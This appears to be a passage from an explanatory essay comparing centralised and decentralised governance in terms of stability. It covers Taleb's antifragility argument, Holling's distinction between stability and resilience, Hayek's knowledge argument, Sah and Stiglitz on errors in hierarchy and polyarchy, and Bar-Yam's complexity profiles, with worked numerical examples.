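# Is decentralised or antifragile governance more stable than centralised rule for complex global systems?

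## What is being compared and what "stable" means

Governance means making and enforcing rules for a group of people, from a village to all of humanity. Under centralised rule, one body makes the binding decisions for the whole system, while under decentralised governance, many units (towns, provinces, sovereign states) decide for themselves within their own areas. People have argued for centuries over which arrangement lasts better. Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for a strong central authority in 1651, arguing that without one, people pursuing their own interests would soon lead a society into insecurity and violence. Thunder's *Monocentrism vs. Polycentrism* contrasts Hobbes's view with one in which order grows out of many local initiatives that custom gradually binds together. Thunder thinks several current disputes depend partly on which view one starts from, such as whether the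 World Health Organization should direct the response to a pandemic or whether the planet needs a single environmental regulator.

These disputes concern complex systems, which have many interacting parts and whose overall behaviour nobody can work out by examining each part separately. A clock is complicated but not complex, since someone who understands every wheel knows what the clock will do. In a banking system, by contrast, every bank can look sound on its own books while the whole system is close to failure, because each bank's safety depends on how the others behave once one of them is in trouble.

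### A strong claim and a weak claim

In its strong form, the claim is that decentralised systems are always more stable than centralised ones. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former businessman who became a professor of risk engineering, comes close to holding it. In an interview, Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014), he said that one generally wants a centralised army "but nothing else". In a 2015 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Taleb and his co-author Gregory Treverton made the same single exception for the military. Centralisation, they argued, trims the everyday departures from the norm, so that things seem to run smoothly, but it packs the turmoil into fewer and much more severe episodes. (Taleb has a more general argument behind this, from what he calls antifragility, the property of gaining from disorder.)

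The weak form is that decentralised systems are more stable against some shocks, at some scales or for some tasks. Someone who holds it can want schools under local control and still want one body to track epidemics, a task that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. One good counterexample defeats the strong form, while the weak form is harder to refute. But its defenders can also use it to avoid criticism, because it tells us little until they name the shocks, scales and tasks.

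Much of what Taleb says fits the weak form better. The city-states he admires lived under empires that gave them some protection, and in the interview he agreed that the European Union is a good construction because its members share a common framework but keep much of their own power. He also insists that size matters more than anything else. He and Treverton count Singapore, an autocratic city-state, as a success and attribute that success to its small size. If they are right, some of the credit given to decentralisation belongs to smallness, and comparing, say, Switzerland with the Soviet Union does not separate their effects.

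### Three things that "decentralised" runs together

"Decentralised" can describe who decides, how closely the units are connected, or how alike they are. These vary separately, and much confusion comes from proving something about one and then claiming it for another.

In the political sense, decentralisation is about who decides, and even this is hard to measure. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, notes that local governments' powers and money vary greatly between countries and even within one country, and that figures on local taxes and spending are useful but incomplete.

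Connection is how readily trouble or help in one unit reaches the others, for example through loans, trade, travel or power lines. A system has modularity when it falls into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them, so that a failure tends to stay in the group where it began. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) describes a laboratory enclosure that held a plant-eating mite and a second mite that preyed on it. When both could move freely, the system was unstable and their numbers swung more and more wildly. When researchers added barriers that slowed movement, both species persisted, because mites from patches where they were doing well could resettle patches where they had died out. Complete isolation would have prevented this resettlement.

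Redundancy means having spare or duplicate parts that can take over when one fails; Taleb's example is the second kidney. Likeness between units matters because spares help only if they do not all fail together. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates this with jet engines in an essay that the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. Four engines are safer than one, unless all four came from the same factory and the same rogue employee put the same fault in each. Shocks or errors that tend to strike many units at the same time are called correlated shocks, and having many units protects against them much less than it seems to.

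Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May use simple arithmetic to show how much similarity can matter. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011), they consider $N$ banks and $N$ kinds of asset. Each asset has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of losing so much value that a bank holding only that asset would fail, and the assets rise and fall independently.

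- If each bank holds a different asset, any one bank fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and all of them fail together with probability $\varepsilon^N$.
- If every bank spreads its money equally over all the assets, the banks are identical. Either none fails or all do, and the chance that all do is $N^N\varepsilon^N/N!$.

With five banks and $\varepsilon$ of one in a hundred, spreading the money cuts the risk to any single bank from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 384 million. But it makes losing all five at once about 26 times more likely, raising that risk from 1 in 10 billion to the same 1 in 384 million. (Real assets often fall together, so the actual odds would be far worse in both cases.) The identical banks are more stable if stability means fewer individual bank failures, but less stable if it means a lower risk of losing the whole system.

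This sameness arose without a central planner. Haldane and May say that in the years before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks each had sensible reasons to diversify, but in doing so they came to hold similar assets, raise money in similar ways and manage their risks with the same kind of model. They also lent to one another, and perhaps two-thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over recent decades consisted of claims within the financial system. The system had many decision-makers, but it was tightly connected and increasingly uniform.

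A central authority can also impose modularity. The Volcker rule, which the United States adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, requires banks to keep their ordinary business separate from most speculative trading.

The shape of a network also does not show who holds power in it. Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman (2021) note in *Decentralisation* that the internet's physical network has no single centre, yet Amazon, Facebook and Google have built highly centralised networks of communication and commerce on top of it. Even in a system with no central machine, a small group or a charismatic founder often controls the technical rules that everyone's machine must follow.

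### Five arrangements on the map

Political writers usually compare a handful of arrangements, which differ mainly in who decides.

| Arrangement | Who makes the binding decisions | What the units have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary state | One national government, which can lend powers to local bodies and take them back | National law |
| Federation | A central government and regional governments, each with powers of its own | A constitution above both |
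| Polycentric order | Many formally independent centres, at several levels | Shared rules and some way to settle conflicts |
| Anarchy among states | Each state for itself | Treaties and customs, with no ruler above the states to enforce them |
| World government | One authority for the whole planet, on some subjects or on all | World law |

"Anarchy" here means the absence of a common ruler, as scholars of international relations use the term. It does not imply chaos, and it can be peaceful for long periods. A world government could have the final say on nuclear weapons alone and leave everything else to countries, which would make it a very loose federation.

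The polycentric order is the least familiar of the five and the easiest to mistake for plain fragmentation. The concept goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In a 1961 article, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the term to American metropolitan areas, where dozens of towns, counties and special districts govern side by side. As Ostrom recalls in *Polycentricity*, they meant a political system with many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other. In the passage that Tufts University's *Polycentrism* quotes, the centres also take each other into account, make contracts and cooperate, or "have recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". Aligica and Tarko, in their own *Polycentricity*, include an overarching set of rules in their definition. A polycentric order therefore contains some centralisation, so evidence that such orders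 do well is weak evidence for doing without any common authority. McGinnis, a later scholar of the same school, stresses that Ostrom and his co-authors treated whether formally independent centres really act independently as a question to be answered case by case.

The table sorts arrangements by who decides, so we can infer little about the other two dimensions from a country's row. Under anarchy among states, countries may hardly trade, or they may share supply chains and the same few reserve currencies, as today's countries do. A unitary state may have provinces that grow different crops and could feed themselves, or it may depend on one oil field. Buterin suggests a rough test for connection that also works for states, which is to ask whether both halves would keep going if the system were cut in half.

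### What "stable" can mean

Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, reviewed 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts in ecology and concluded that the word "stability" on its own was "so ambiguous as to be useless". The word is not much clearer in discussions of governments and economies, where it has at least five uses.

"Stable" can mean low variation from year to year, as when a town's water bill never changes by more than one per cent. It can mean a small worst case, as with a farm that often loses a tenth of its harvest but never more. This sense concerns tail risk, the risk of rare events with very large consequences, such as a coup or a financial collapse. "Stable" can also mean fast recovery, as with a power grid that fails every winter but is back within the hour. Finally, it can mean long survival, as with a market that has met on the same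 square for six hundred years despite two fires.

Finally, people call a country stable when it keeps the same rulers or the same rules. Taleb and Treverton see no signs of fragility in Italy, which went through 14 prime ministerial terms in 25 years. They contrast it with Syria, which one family had ruled for about four decades when protests spread across the Middle East in 2011. Civil war followed, though many pundits had expected Syria's police state to withstand the protests. Keeping the same rulers is also different from keeping the same rules, since Italy changed its rulers often but kept its constitution.

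Taleb cares more about keeping the worst case small than about keeping variation low: "I would rather have a lot of small problems than one large problem." That may well be the right preference, but someone who shares all his beliefs about how systems behave could weigh the two differently.

Good performance on one measure can also hide bad performance on another. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes Caribbean coral reefs that repeatedly recovered from devastating storms and had a reputation for great resilience. In the 1980s a disease killed off sea urchins, and the reefs collapsed over a large area. Strong links between reefs can explain both the recoveries and the collapse. Organisms from healthy reefs repair a damaged neighbour, but the same links can spread a collapse once conditions have worsened past some threshold.

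### Holling's distinction

The most influential attempt to sort this out is the 1973 article by the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling that also describes the mites. Holling defined stability as a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as a system's ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between its parts.

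A ball in a bowl illustrates Holling's distinction between stability and resilience. The bottom of the bowl is the equilibrium. Stability is how quickly the ball rolls back to the bottom after a push. Resilience depends on how wide the bowl is and how high the lowest point of its rim stands above the bottom. In a steep but tiny bowl, the ball returns quickly, but a small push can send it over the rim. It then ends up somewhere else, perhaps in another bowl, however quickly it used to roll back.

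His main example is the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the forests of eastern Canada. Between outbreaks, natural enemies keep the budworm very rare, and balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. When mature fir stands coincide with a run of unusually dry years, the budworm multiplies faster than its enemies can respond and kills most of the mature fir. It then runs short of food and becomes rare again, while the surviving spruce and birch, along with young fir, grow up in the gaps. This had happened six times since the early 1700s. Measured by variation, the system looks very unstable, yet the swings keep all three kinds of tree in the forest. By contrast, the commercial fish of the Great Lakes lived in sheltered, uniform waters and their numbers were fairly steady, but human disturbance upset them easily.

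Holling later renamed quick return "engineering resilience" and persistence "ecological resilience" in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). This was perhaps unfortunate, because "resilience" now covered both properties. People also use the word both ways in ordinary speech, calling a city resilient if it recovers from a shock or if it keeps working through one. *Unifying the concepts of stability and resilience in ecology* (Van Meerbeek, Jucker and Svenning, 2021) traces two schools of research, one for each property, which developed in parallel and ended with diverging definitions.

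Holling's 1996 essay reports several cases where steadiness was dangerous, but it also gives a reason to doubt that it always is. On African grasslands, herds of wild animals grazed hard and moved on, which preserved both drought-resistant and fast-growing grasses. Ranchers replaced this with steady, moderate grazing, the drought-resistant grasses lost ground, and a drought could then turn the land to shrub. But Holling also looked for counterexamples and found one in warm-blooded animals, which hold their body temperature within a narrow band. This leaves them less margin for error, since they can survive a range of internal temperatures of about 20 degrees Celsius, against about 40 for land animals that do not regulate theirs. Yet birds and mammals have flourished. A defender of central government could reasonably ask why a state should be more like a ranch than like a mammal.

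These ideas carry over to politics only to a limited extent. A forest persists through the death of most of its mature fir, and people aren't concerned for the trees themselves. But when a world order persists because failing states are free to fail, the people living in those states can suffer. How much suffering is acceptable for the sake of persistence is a question of value that we cannot settle with ecology.

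### Two invented countries

Suppose two countries, Alder and Birch, have the same long-run growth trend over fifty years. Every fifth year, Alder has a crisis in which output drops 4% below trend and the government falls, but output is back on trend by the next year. One party rules Birch for forty years without a crisis. In year 41, output drops 30% below trend and the constitution is scrapped. The output gap then closes by three percentage points a year.

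| Measure | Alder | Birch | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of crises | 10 | 1 | Birch |
| Typical swing around trend (standard deviation), years 1 to 40 | 1.6 points | 0 | Birch |
| The same, years 1 to 50 | 1.6 points | 7.6 points | Alder |
| Worst year | 4% below trend | 30% below trend | Alder |
| Time to recover from a crisis | 1 year | 10 years | Alder |
| Total output lost, in years' worth of output | 0.4 | 1.65 | Alder |
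| Changes of government, years 1 to 40 | 8 | 0 | Birch |
| Constitution survives fifty years | Yes | No | Alder |

The two swing measures use the same formula but produce opposite results, only because one stops ten years earlier. Measured at year 40, Birch is ahead of or level with Alder on every row. The size of Birch's collapse also matters. If Birch had lost only 10% of its output and closed the gap in four years, its total loss would have been a quarter of a year's output, less than Alder's, though its worst year would still have been worse.

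Grimm and Wissel propose a checklist to avoid this sort of confusion. Anyone who calls a system stable should state the variable, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scale in space and time. "Birch is stable" leaves out nearly all of these, whereas "Birch's output stayed on trend for forty years in which no large shock struck" is true but more modest. The review *Advancing our understanding of ecological stability* found that even ecologists typically measure only one or two kinds of stability at a time, and against a single disturbance.

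The numbers don't show that Birch is centralised and Alder decentralised. A federation whose states all borrowed from the same lenders could produce Birch's record, and a unitary state with frequent elections could produce Alder's. A calm record also doesn't show that a collapse is coming, since a third country might be just as calm for forty years and then stay calm for forty more.

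## The theoretical case for spreading decisions: local knowledge, variety and independent errors

Theorists give three main reasons to expect a system with many decision-makers to avoid a collapse like Birch's. Local people know things that a centre cannot learn in time, many separate units can take a wider range of actions than a single unit, and the mistakes of many rulers partly cancel out. These arguments don't rest on historical cases, so the way to test them is to examine the assumptions behind each.

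### What a centre cannot know

Friedrich Hayek aimed the knowledge argument at fellow economists who thought a planning board could run a whole economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he granted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. But he thought much useful knowledge is about "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine stands idle, and another knows that a warehouse has surplus stock. He also cites the shipper who earns a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

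People have to turn local knowledge into statistics to pass it to a centre, and statistics group together things that differ in place, quality and other details. A ministry may know that the country has 10,000 tonnes of coal without knowing that a tenth of it is wet and another tenth is behind a broken bridge. The knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change, so solving them depends on how fast somebody reacts.

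Hayek noticed that an economy's totals are much steadier than its details. He rejected the idea that random ups and downs cancel out, because he thought an economy had too few elements for that. He argued that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". His argument links stability to fast recovery, since a shortage ends sooner if the people who can fill it don't have to wait for instructions.

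Hayek argued that people with local knowledge also need information that helps them fit their decisions in with everyone else's. In a market, prices provide that information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and users of tin economise or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, so their users also adjust. Tens of thousands of people respond in the right way, though perhaps only a handful know why tin became scarcer.

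This makes it harder to apply the argument to governments. Twenty provinces have no price to help them decide how much each should spend on watching for epidemics, and neighbouring states have none to help them decide how many soldiers are enough. Hayek said that nearly all social life poses the same problem, and he mentioned language and inherited customs as other ways of using knowledge that no one person has. Still, by his own account decentralisation is only part of the answer, and a group of governments needs something that does what prices do in a market.

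### Whether computing power answers Hayek

Critics of planning argue that a planner could not calculate the best plan and could not get honest information to calculate with. In *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), Murat Ova, an independent researcher who argues that market prices will persist, separates these claims and concedes much of the first. He imagines a plan with ten billion variables and a computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second. An older method needs about $N^{3.5}$ operations for $N$ variables, which would take this computer roughly three billion years. A newer one needs about $N^{2.37}$, which would take about six days.

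Real economies are harder than this because they involve all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a steel mill, and most computer scientists expect no fast exact method for that class of problem. But Ova also admits that markets do not find the exact best answer either. They find a workable one, and a planner could aim for that too, so the difficulty of the exact problem is little evidence about which arrangement is better.

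More computing power would not make people report their needs honestly to a central planner. Suppose a board asks every factory how much steel it needs and shares out steel according to the answers. Requests are free, so every manager exaggerates and the board learns very little. The board could charge managers for what they request, but that would bring back prices. Abbott's *Complex Systems + Systems Engineering = Complex Systems Engineering* describes how applicants learn to word their requests to suit fixed rules, and how they bribe or pressure officials who have discretion.

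Ova supports this with a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. When a buyer and a seller each know privately what an item is worth to them, no procedure can at once draw out honest answers, keep participation voluntary, balance its budget and ensure that every worthwhile sale goes ahead. The theorem covers private haggling as well as planning, so it supports decentralisation less than it seems to. The argument still supports making people bear the cost of their own claims, but a central government can do that, for example by auctioning permits to pollute. Ova accepts that his argument does not cover a system of state-owned firms that trade at real market prices.

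A centre might also avoid asking people anything and watch what they do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that artificial intelligence turns much of the knowledge that Hayek thought could not travel into data that a head office can store and use. They give the example of Walmart, whose headquarters analyses detailed sales records from its shops. In their model, a head office deals with $N$ local managers and can process $K$ of their units at a time. The number $\lambda$ is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when the head office coordinates the units, and $\alpha$ is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. If local knowledge cannot travel, local ownership always produces more. If it can, central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

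$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With ten shops and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, a head office that can process only two shops needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by more than 6.2. That threshold falls to 1.24 if the head office can process all ten.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move from the centre outwards. A café chain's head office has its own hard-won knowledge of marketing and supply, and a café owner who could get this from a machine might no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about whole economies. The model compares how much organisations produce, not how they fare in their worst year, so it is limited as evidence about stability.

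Ova's different answer to the watching planner is that sales records are informative because people were spending their own money, so a planner who abolished the market would stop the supply of data. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace markets altogether, but it doesn't answer the case for a centre that leaves markets in place and learns from them.

### Variety and scale

The second argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, is that a system can cope only if it has at least as many possible responses as there are situations that call for different ones. If a hundred situations each need their own response and a government has ten, it will get at least ninety wrong. Even with a hundred responses, it must still pick the right one each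 time. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) connects the law to a theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

Twenty towns that each choose among ten policies can produce $10^{20}$ combinations, while a ministry that sets one policy for everyone can produce ten. This difference seems to favour decentralisation heavily, but the law of requisite variety counts only situations that need different responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poison with only two actions, moving about more or moving about less. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) points out that the law also leaves out size. A solid surface can withstand raindrops without responding to each one, but a system has to respond to a large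 shock on a matching scale.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, extend the law of requisite variety to account for scale. They measure complexity as the length of the description needed to specify a system's behaviour, which for $N$ equally likely behaviours is $\log_2 N$ bits. They measure scale by the number of parts that act together. A graph of complexity against scale is the system's complexity profile. To be effective, a system must match the complexity of its environment at every scale where the environment demands a response.

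A simple example is four towns that each face one yes-or-no choice. The table's entry for each scale is the number of bits that describe choices made by at least that many towns together.

| How the towns decide | Possible joint outcomes | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| In two pairs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All as one | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

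The sum is always 4. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam show that this holds generally: for a fixed set of parts with fixed behaviours, the area under the complexity profile is the same however the parts are organised. Coordination can therefore only move complexity from small scales to large ones. Towns do best deciding alone when each has a different pothole to fix, but they need to act together when a flood requires four crews on the same wall.

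The trade-off applies only to a "fixed set". A factory that buys new machines can make more kinds of goods and more of each, and people who start talking to each other gain new behaviours. A government with a better civil service may therefore improve on both sides of the trade-off, so comparing a rich federation with a poor unitary state would not reveal it.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam use healthcare as an example of a sector with both kinds of task. Making and delivering vaccines is a large task with little variety, because health workers do the same thing for nearly everyone, so it suits a large top-down organisation. Individual patients' cases vary widely, so managing them needs local capacity. The same law therefore supports a centre for the first task and local bodies for the second, and they conclude that no type of hierarchy is better in itself. But they think command economies failed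 because allocating a country's resources is too complex for any group at the top.

The boundaries between units matter as well as their number. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine two pairs of friends trying to move two 200-pound couches. Each person can lift 100 pounds and can coordinate only with their own friend. If each couch gets one person from each pair, neither couch moves, although the group has enough strength to lift both. Provinces whose borders cut across river basins would have the same difficulty. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam suggest that some American policies may suit cities better than states, because large cities often have more in common with each other than with the countryside around them.

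These ideas are more useful for thinking than for prediction. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam did not calculate the profile of any real government, and they argue that rough comparisons are enough when the mismatch is large. The reasoning can become circular, because anyone can describe a failed policy as a mismatch afterwards.

In his master's thesis, *The Application of Complex Systems Science to Political Philosophy*, Benjamin House (2021) argues that because modern civilisation is complex, governments need above all to adapt, and so the burden of proof lies on whoever wants larger jurisdictions or more centralised power. He makes exceptions for grave moral harm and for collective problems that have no other solution. The trade-off alone does not establish this burden, because it is symmetrical. House also needs the premise that most of the dangers governments face are small and varied. But the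 connections that make the modern world complex also produce pandemics and worldwide financial crashes, which are large and affect many places in much the same way.

Some arrangements lie between full independence and full control. In *Governance as a complex, networked, democratic, satisfiability problem*, Hébert-Dufresne, Landry and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 people making linked decisions. For example, a town might be able to turn a plot of land into a reservoir or farmland, but not both, and either use would need a tax rise. If residents vote on each issue separately, they may approve both uses and reject the tax. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues gave each decision to a group and varied the groups' size and overlap. Small groups with some members in common made reasonably consistent and reasonably popular decisions, even when the population was polarised. But the simulated people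 had opinions and no interests to protect, so the model leaves out the hardest part of Hayek's problem, which is that people may have reason to mislead one another.

### Two checks or two chances

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that a wrong decision at the top affects more of the system and is harder to reverse. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) studied how an organisation's structure changes which mistakes it makes. They assumed that managers judge projects imperfectly, and compared a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if both the lower and the higher manager approve it, with a polyarchy, where either manager can approve it alone.

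Suppose each manager approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and their errors are independent. The hierarchy approves a project only if both managers do, so it approves a good one with probability $0.8^2=0.64$ and a bad one with probability $0.3^2=0.09$. The polyarchy rejects a project only if both managers do, so it approves a good one with probability $1-0.2^2=0.96$ and a bad one with probability $1-0.7^2=0.51$. The polyarchy therefore approves more good projects than the hierarchy, but also more bad ones.

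Which structure is better depends on the payoffs. The next table gives the average result per project under three sets of payoffs, assuming that half of all projects are good. It includes a committee of three that decides by majority, a structure Sah analysed later.

| Who must approve | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Good +1, bad −1 | Good +1, bad −10 | Good +10, bad −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
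| One manager | 80% | 30% | 0.25 | −1.10 | 3.85 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 0.28 | −0.13 | 3.16 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 0.23 | −2.07 | 4.55 |
| At least two of three | 90% | 22% | 0.34 | −0.63 | 4.37 |

Requiring both managers to approve is clearly best when a bad project does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, while letting either go ahead is best when those proportions are reversed. Sah recalls that almost every large office-equipment firm except Xerox saw little future in photocopying, so a single firm in charge of the industry would probably have turned it down. But many separate deciders are a poor safeguard against projects that could ruin everyone, because any one of them can go ahead.

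The committee does best when the stakes are even, which weakens the case for splitting up a state on these grounds. A central government can get independent judgement from internal bodies, such as courts, auditors or a second chamber, while still deciding for the whole country. Independence matters in every row except the first, where there is only one manager. If the second and third managers always agree with the first, every structure passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

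### Many rulers instead of one

Sah (1991) applies the same thinking to whole societies in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*. He calls a society more centralised when fewer people share authority over it, and compares these people to investment managers who each handle an equal part of the country's wealth. If the managers are drawn at random from the same pool and act independently, the country's expected wealth is the same with one manager as with many, but its actual wealth varies more with one.

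Sah conjectured that centralised societies will have more volatile performance, and economists have since tested this across countries. He did not claim that they do worse on average or cannot do very well. A country with one powerful ruler may get Lee Kuan Yew, whom many credit with Singapore's success, or Idi Amin of Uganda. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) contains a related result. If a few people appoint everyone else, the quality of managers varies more over time, because a good appointer fills the organisation with good people and a bad one fills it with bad people.

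We can put a number on the benefit of many rulers. Let $X_i$ be the performance of unit $i$, let each unit have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two units have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average over $n$ equal units contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

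With a single ruler, $n=1$ and the variance is $\sigma^2$. The table gives the variance for other cases as a percentage of that.

| Number of units | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 20 | 5% | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 10.5% | 30.4% |

Twenty equal units with independent errors cut the variance to 5% of a single ruler's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 33.5%, about the same as with three independent units. Adding units cannot bring it below $\rho\sigma^2$, so at that correlation going from 20 units to 200 reduces the variance very little, whereas keeping 20 units and reducing the correlation to 0.1 cuts it by more than half. Unequal size also weakens the effect. If one of twenty independent units holds half the wealth and the others split the rest equally, the variance is 26% of the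 single ruler's rather than 5%.

Sah thinks the difference matters most when a country can fall below a point from which recovery is slow, as when it loses its credit rating and cannot borrow cheaply for years. Suppose performance follows a bell curve and this point lies two standard deviations below a single ruler's average. The single ruler falls below it about once in 44 tries. The average of twenty units with a correlation of 0.3 falls below it about once in 3,600, and the average of twenty independent units practically never does. These odds probably understate the risk for the twenty units, since Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam warn that extreme events are far more common than a bell curve implies when parts depend on each other.

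Defenders of central rule argue that a society with few rulers can choose them more carefully. Sah's example is the Chinese imperial bureaucracy, which selected a small number of powerful officials by examination for about two thousand years. He replies that candidates learn to pass the test by paying for coaching, and that no one can foresee which abilities a society will need, so a larger group of rulers is more likely to include someone with the right ones. Sah allows that economies of scale may also favour central rule, but he thinks one bad dictator can wipe out the gain in a few years.

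Hayek's doubt about the law of large numbers also applies here, because a country has few provinces and the world has only about two hundred states. But Sah's effect does not need many units, since five independent ones already remove 80% of the variance. Hayek's traders notice a failure and make up for it, whereas the errors of Sah's units average out without the units helping one another.

### What the units must be like

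Hayek's argument and the law of requisite variety both assume that places differ. If every province needed the same response, a centre would lose little by ordering it everywhere. Sah's argument would apply even to twenty identical provinces, as long as their rulers' judgements differed.

The arguments about error also assume that units make mistakes independently, which is hard to achieve. Governments hire advisers from the same universities, read the same forecasts and copy each other. The banks that Haldane and May studied came to hold similar assets without being told to. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam value links between cities because cities can adopt each other's good policies, but they add that very strong links produce groupthink. A federation that learns quickly from its best member will also spread that member's mistakes quickly, which makes errors across the federation less independent.

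Finally, all three arguments assume that units do not harm one another. Sah's investment managers lose only the money they hold, and the variance formula has no term for one unit's failure damaging another. Ova notes that the mathematical results on the efficiency of prices hold only where no one's choices harm others in ways that prices don't reflect. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's rule of thumb is to decide separately about independent parts of a system and jointly about dependent ones. A province that dams a river may know its own valley perfectly and make no error by its own standards, yet still leave the province downstream without water.

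## Taleb's argument from antifragility

Taleb's case for spreading power begins with the claim that one large mistake does more damage than ten mistakes a tenth its size, because damage usually grows faster than the shock that causes it. Sah counts the two as equal when he averages the results of many rulers. Taleb built his claim into a general theory of what breaks and what improves under stress, then applied it to governments.

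### One stone or a thousand pebbles

In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of *Antifragile*, Taleb (2012) retells a rabbinical story about a king who swears in anger to crush his son with a large stone. The king regrets the oath but cannot break it, so an adviser suggests cutting the stone into pebbles and throwing those instead. Similarly, driving a car into a wall once at 50 miles an hour does far more damage than hitting it ten times at 5.

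Taleb thinks that large shocks must do disproportionately more harm than small ones to anything fragile, because small shocks are so much more common. The earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day. If harm to a house were proportional to the size of each tremor, the tiny ones would have added up and brought it down long ago. A house that is still standing must therefore be nearly immune to small tremors, though a large one may destroy it. The reasoning is weaker for governments, since a government that repairs small damage as it goes could survive even if harm were proportional.

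### Measuring fragility

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, turned the idea into a definition. Suppose an outcome $x$, such as a country's output, varies around a normal level $\Omega$ with probability density $p(x)$, and the country breaks if $x$ falls below some level $K$. The average shortfall below normal is

$$s^-=\int_{-\infty}^{\Omega}(\Omega-x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

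and the part of it that comes from outcomes beyond the breaking point is

$$\xi(K)=\int_{-\infty}^{K}(\Omega-x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

The fragility of the system at $K$ is $\partial\xi/\partial s^-$, the rate at which the shortfall in the far left tail grows as the average shortfall grows.

For example, suppose a country's output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the country breaks when output falls 2 points below normal. The average shortfall is then 0.399 points, of which only 0.054 comes from outcomes beyond the breaking point. If the standard deviation is really 1.1, the average shortfall rises by 0.040 and the part beyond the breaking point rises by 0.030. That part accounts for three-quarters of the increase, so the country's fragility over that change is about 0.75. A 10% error in estimating ordinary variability raises the expected loss from disasters by 56%.

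Usually nobody knows the probabilities of rare outcomes well enough to do this calculation. Taleb and Douady therefore look at how the system responds to an outside stress, such as an earthquake or a fall in the oil price. They prove that the system is more fragile than the stress itself if its response is concave in the left tail, meaning that each further increase in the stress does more harm than the last. For a bell curve, the result covers breaking points more than about 1.6 standard deviations below normal. So one can detect fragility from the shape of the response without knowing the probabilities.

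Suppose the outcome of a shock of size $x$ is $f(x)=-x^2$. A steady shock of 10 gives $f(10)=-100$. If the shock instead swings by 5 either way, so that it is 15 half the time and 5 the other half, the outcomes are $-225$ and $-25$, and the average is $-125$. The average shock has not changed, but variability has made the result worse by 25. Taleb and West (2023), in *Working With Convex Responses*, use the same comparison to study how a tumour responds to even and uneven doses of a drug. For a swing of $\lambda$, the effect of variability is

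$$\frac{f(x+\lambda)+f(x-\lambda)}{2}-f(x)\approx\frac{\lambda^2}{2}f''(x),$$

which for $-x^2$ is exactly $-\lambda^2$. It is negative whenever the response is concave. (If we write harm as a positive cost $x^2$, the same curve bends upwards and is convex, so "convex harm" and "concave response" describe the same thing.)

Taleb and Douady apply the test to an invented government that expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If those two rates are equally likely, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion, so the government has underestimated it by more than a third by treating its unemployment forecast as certain.

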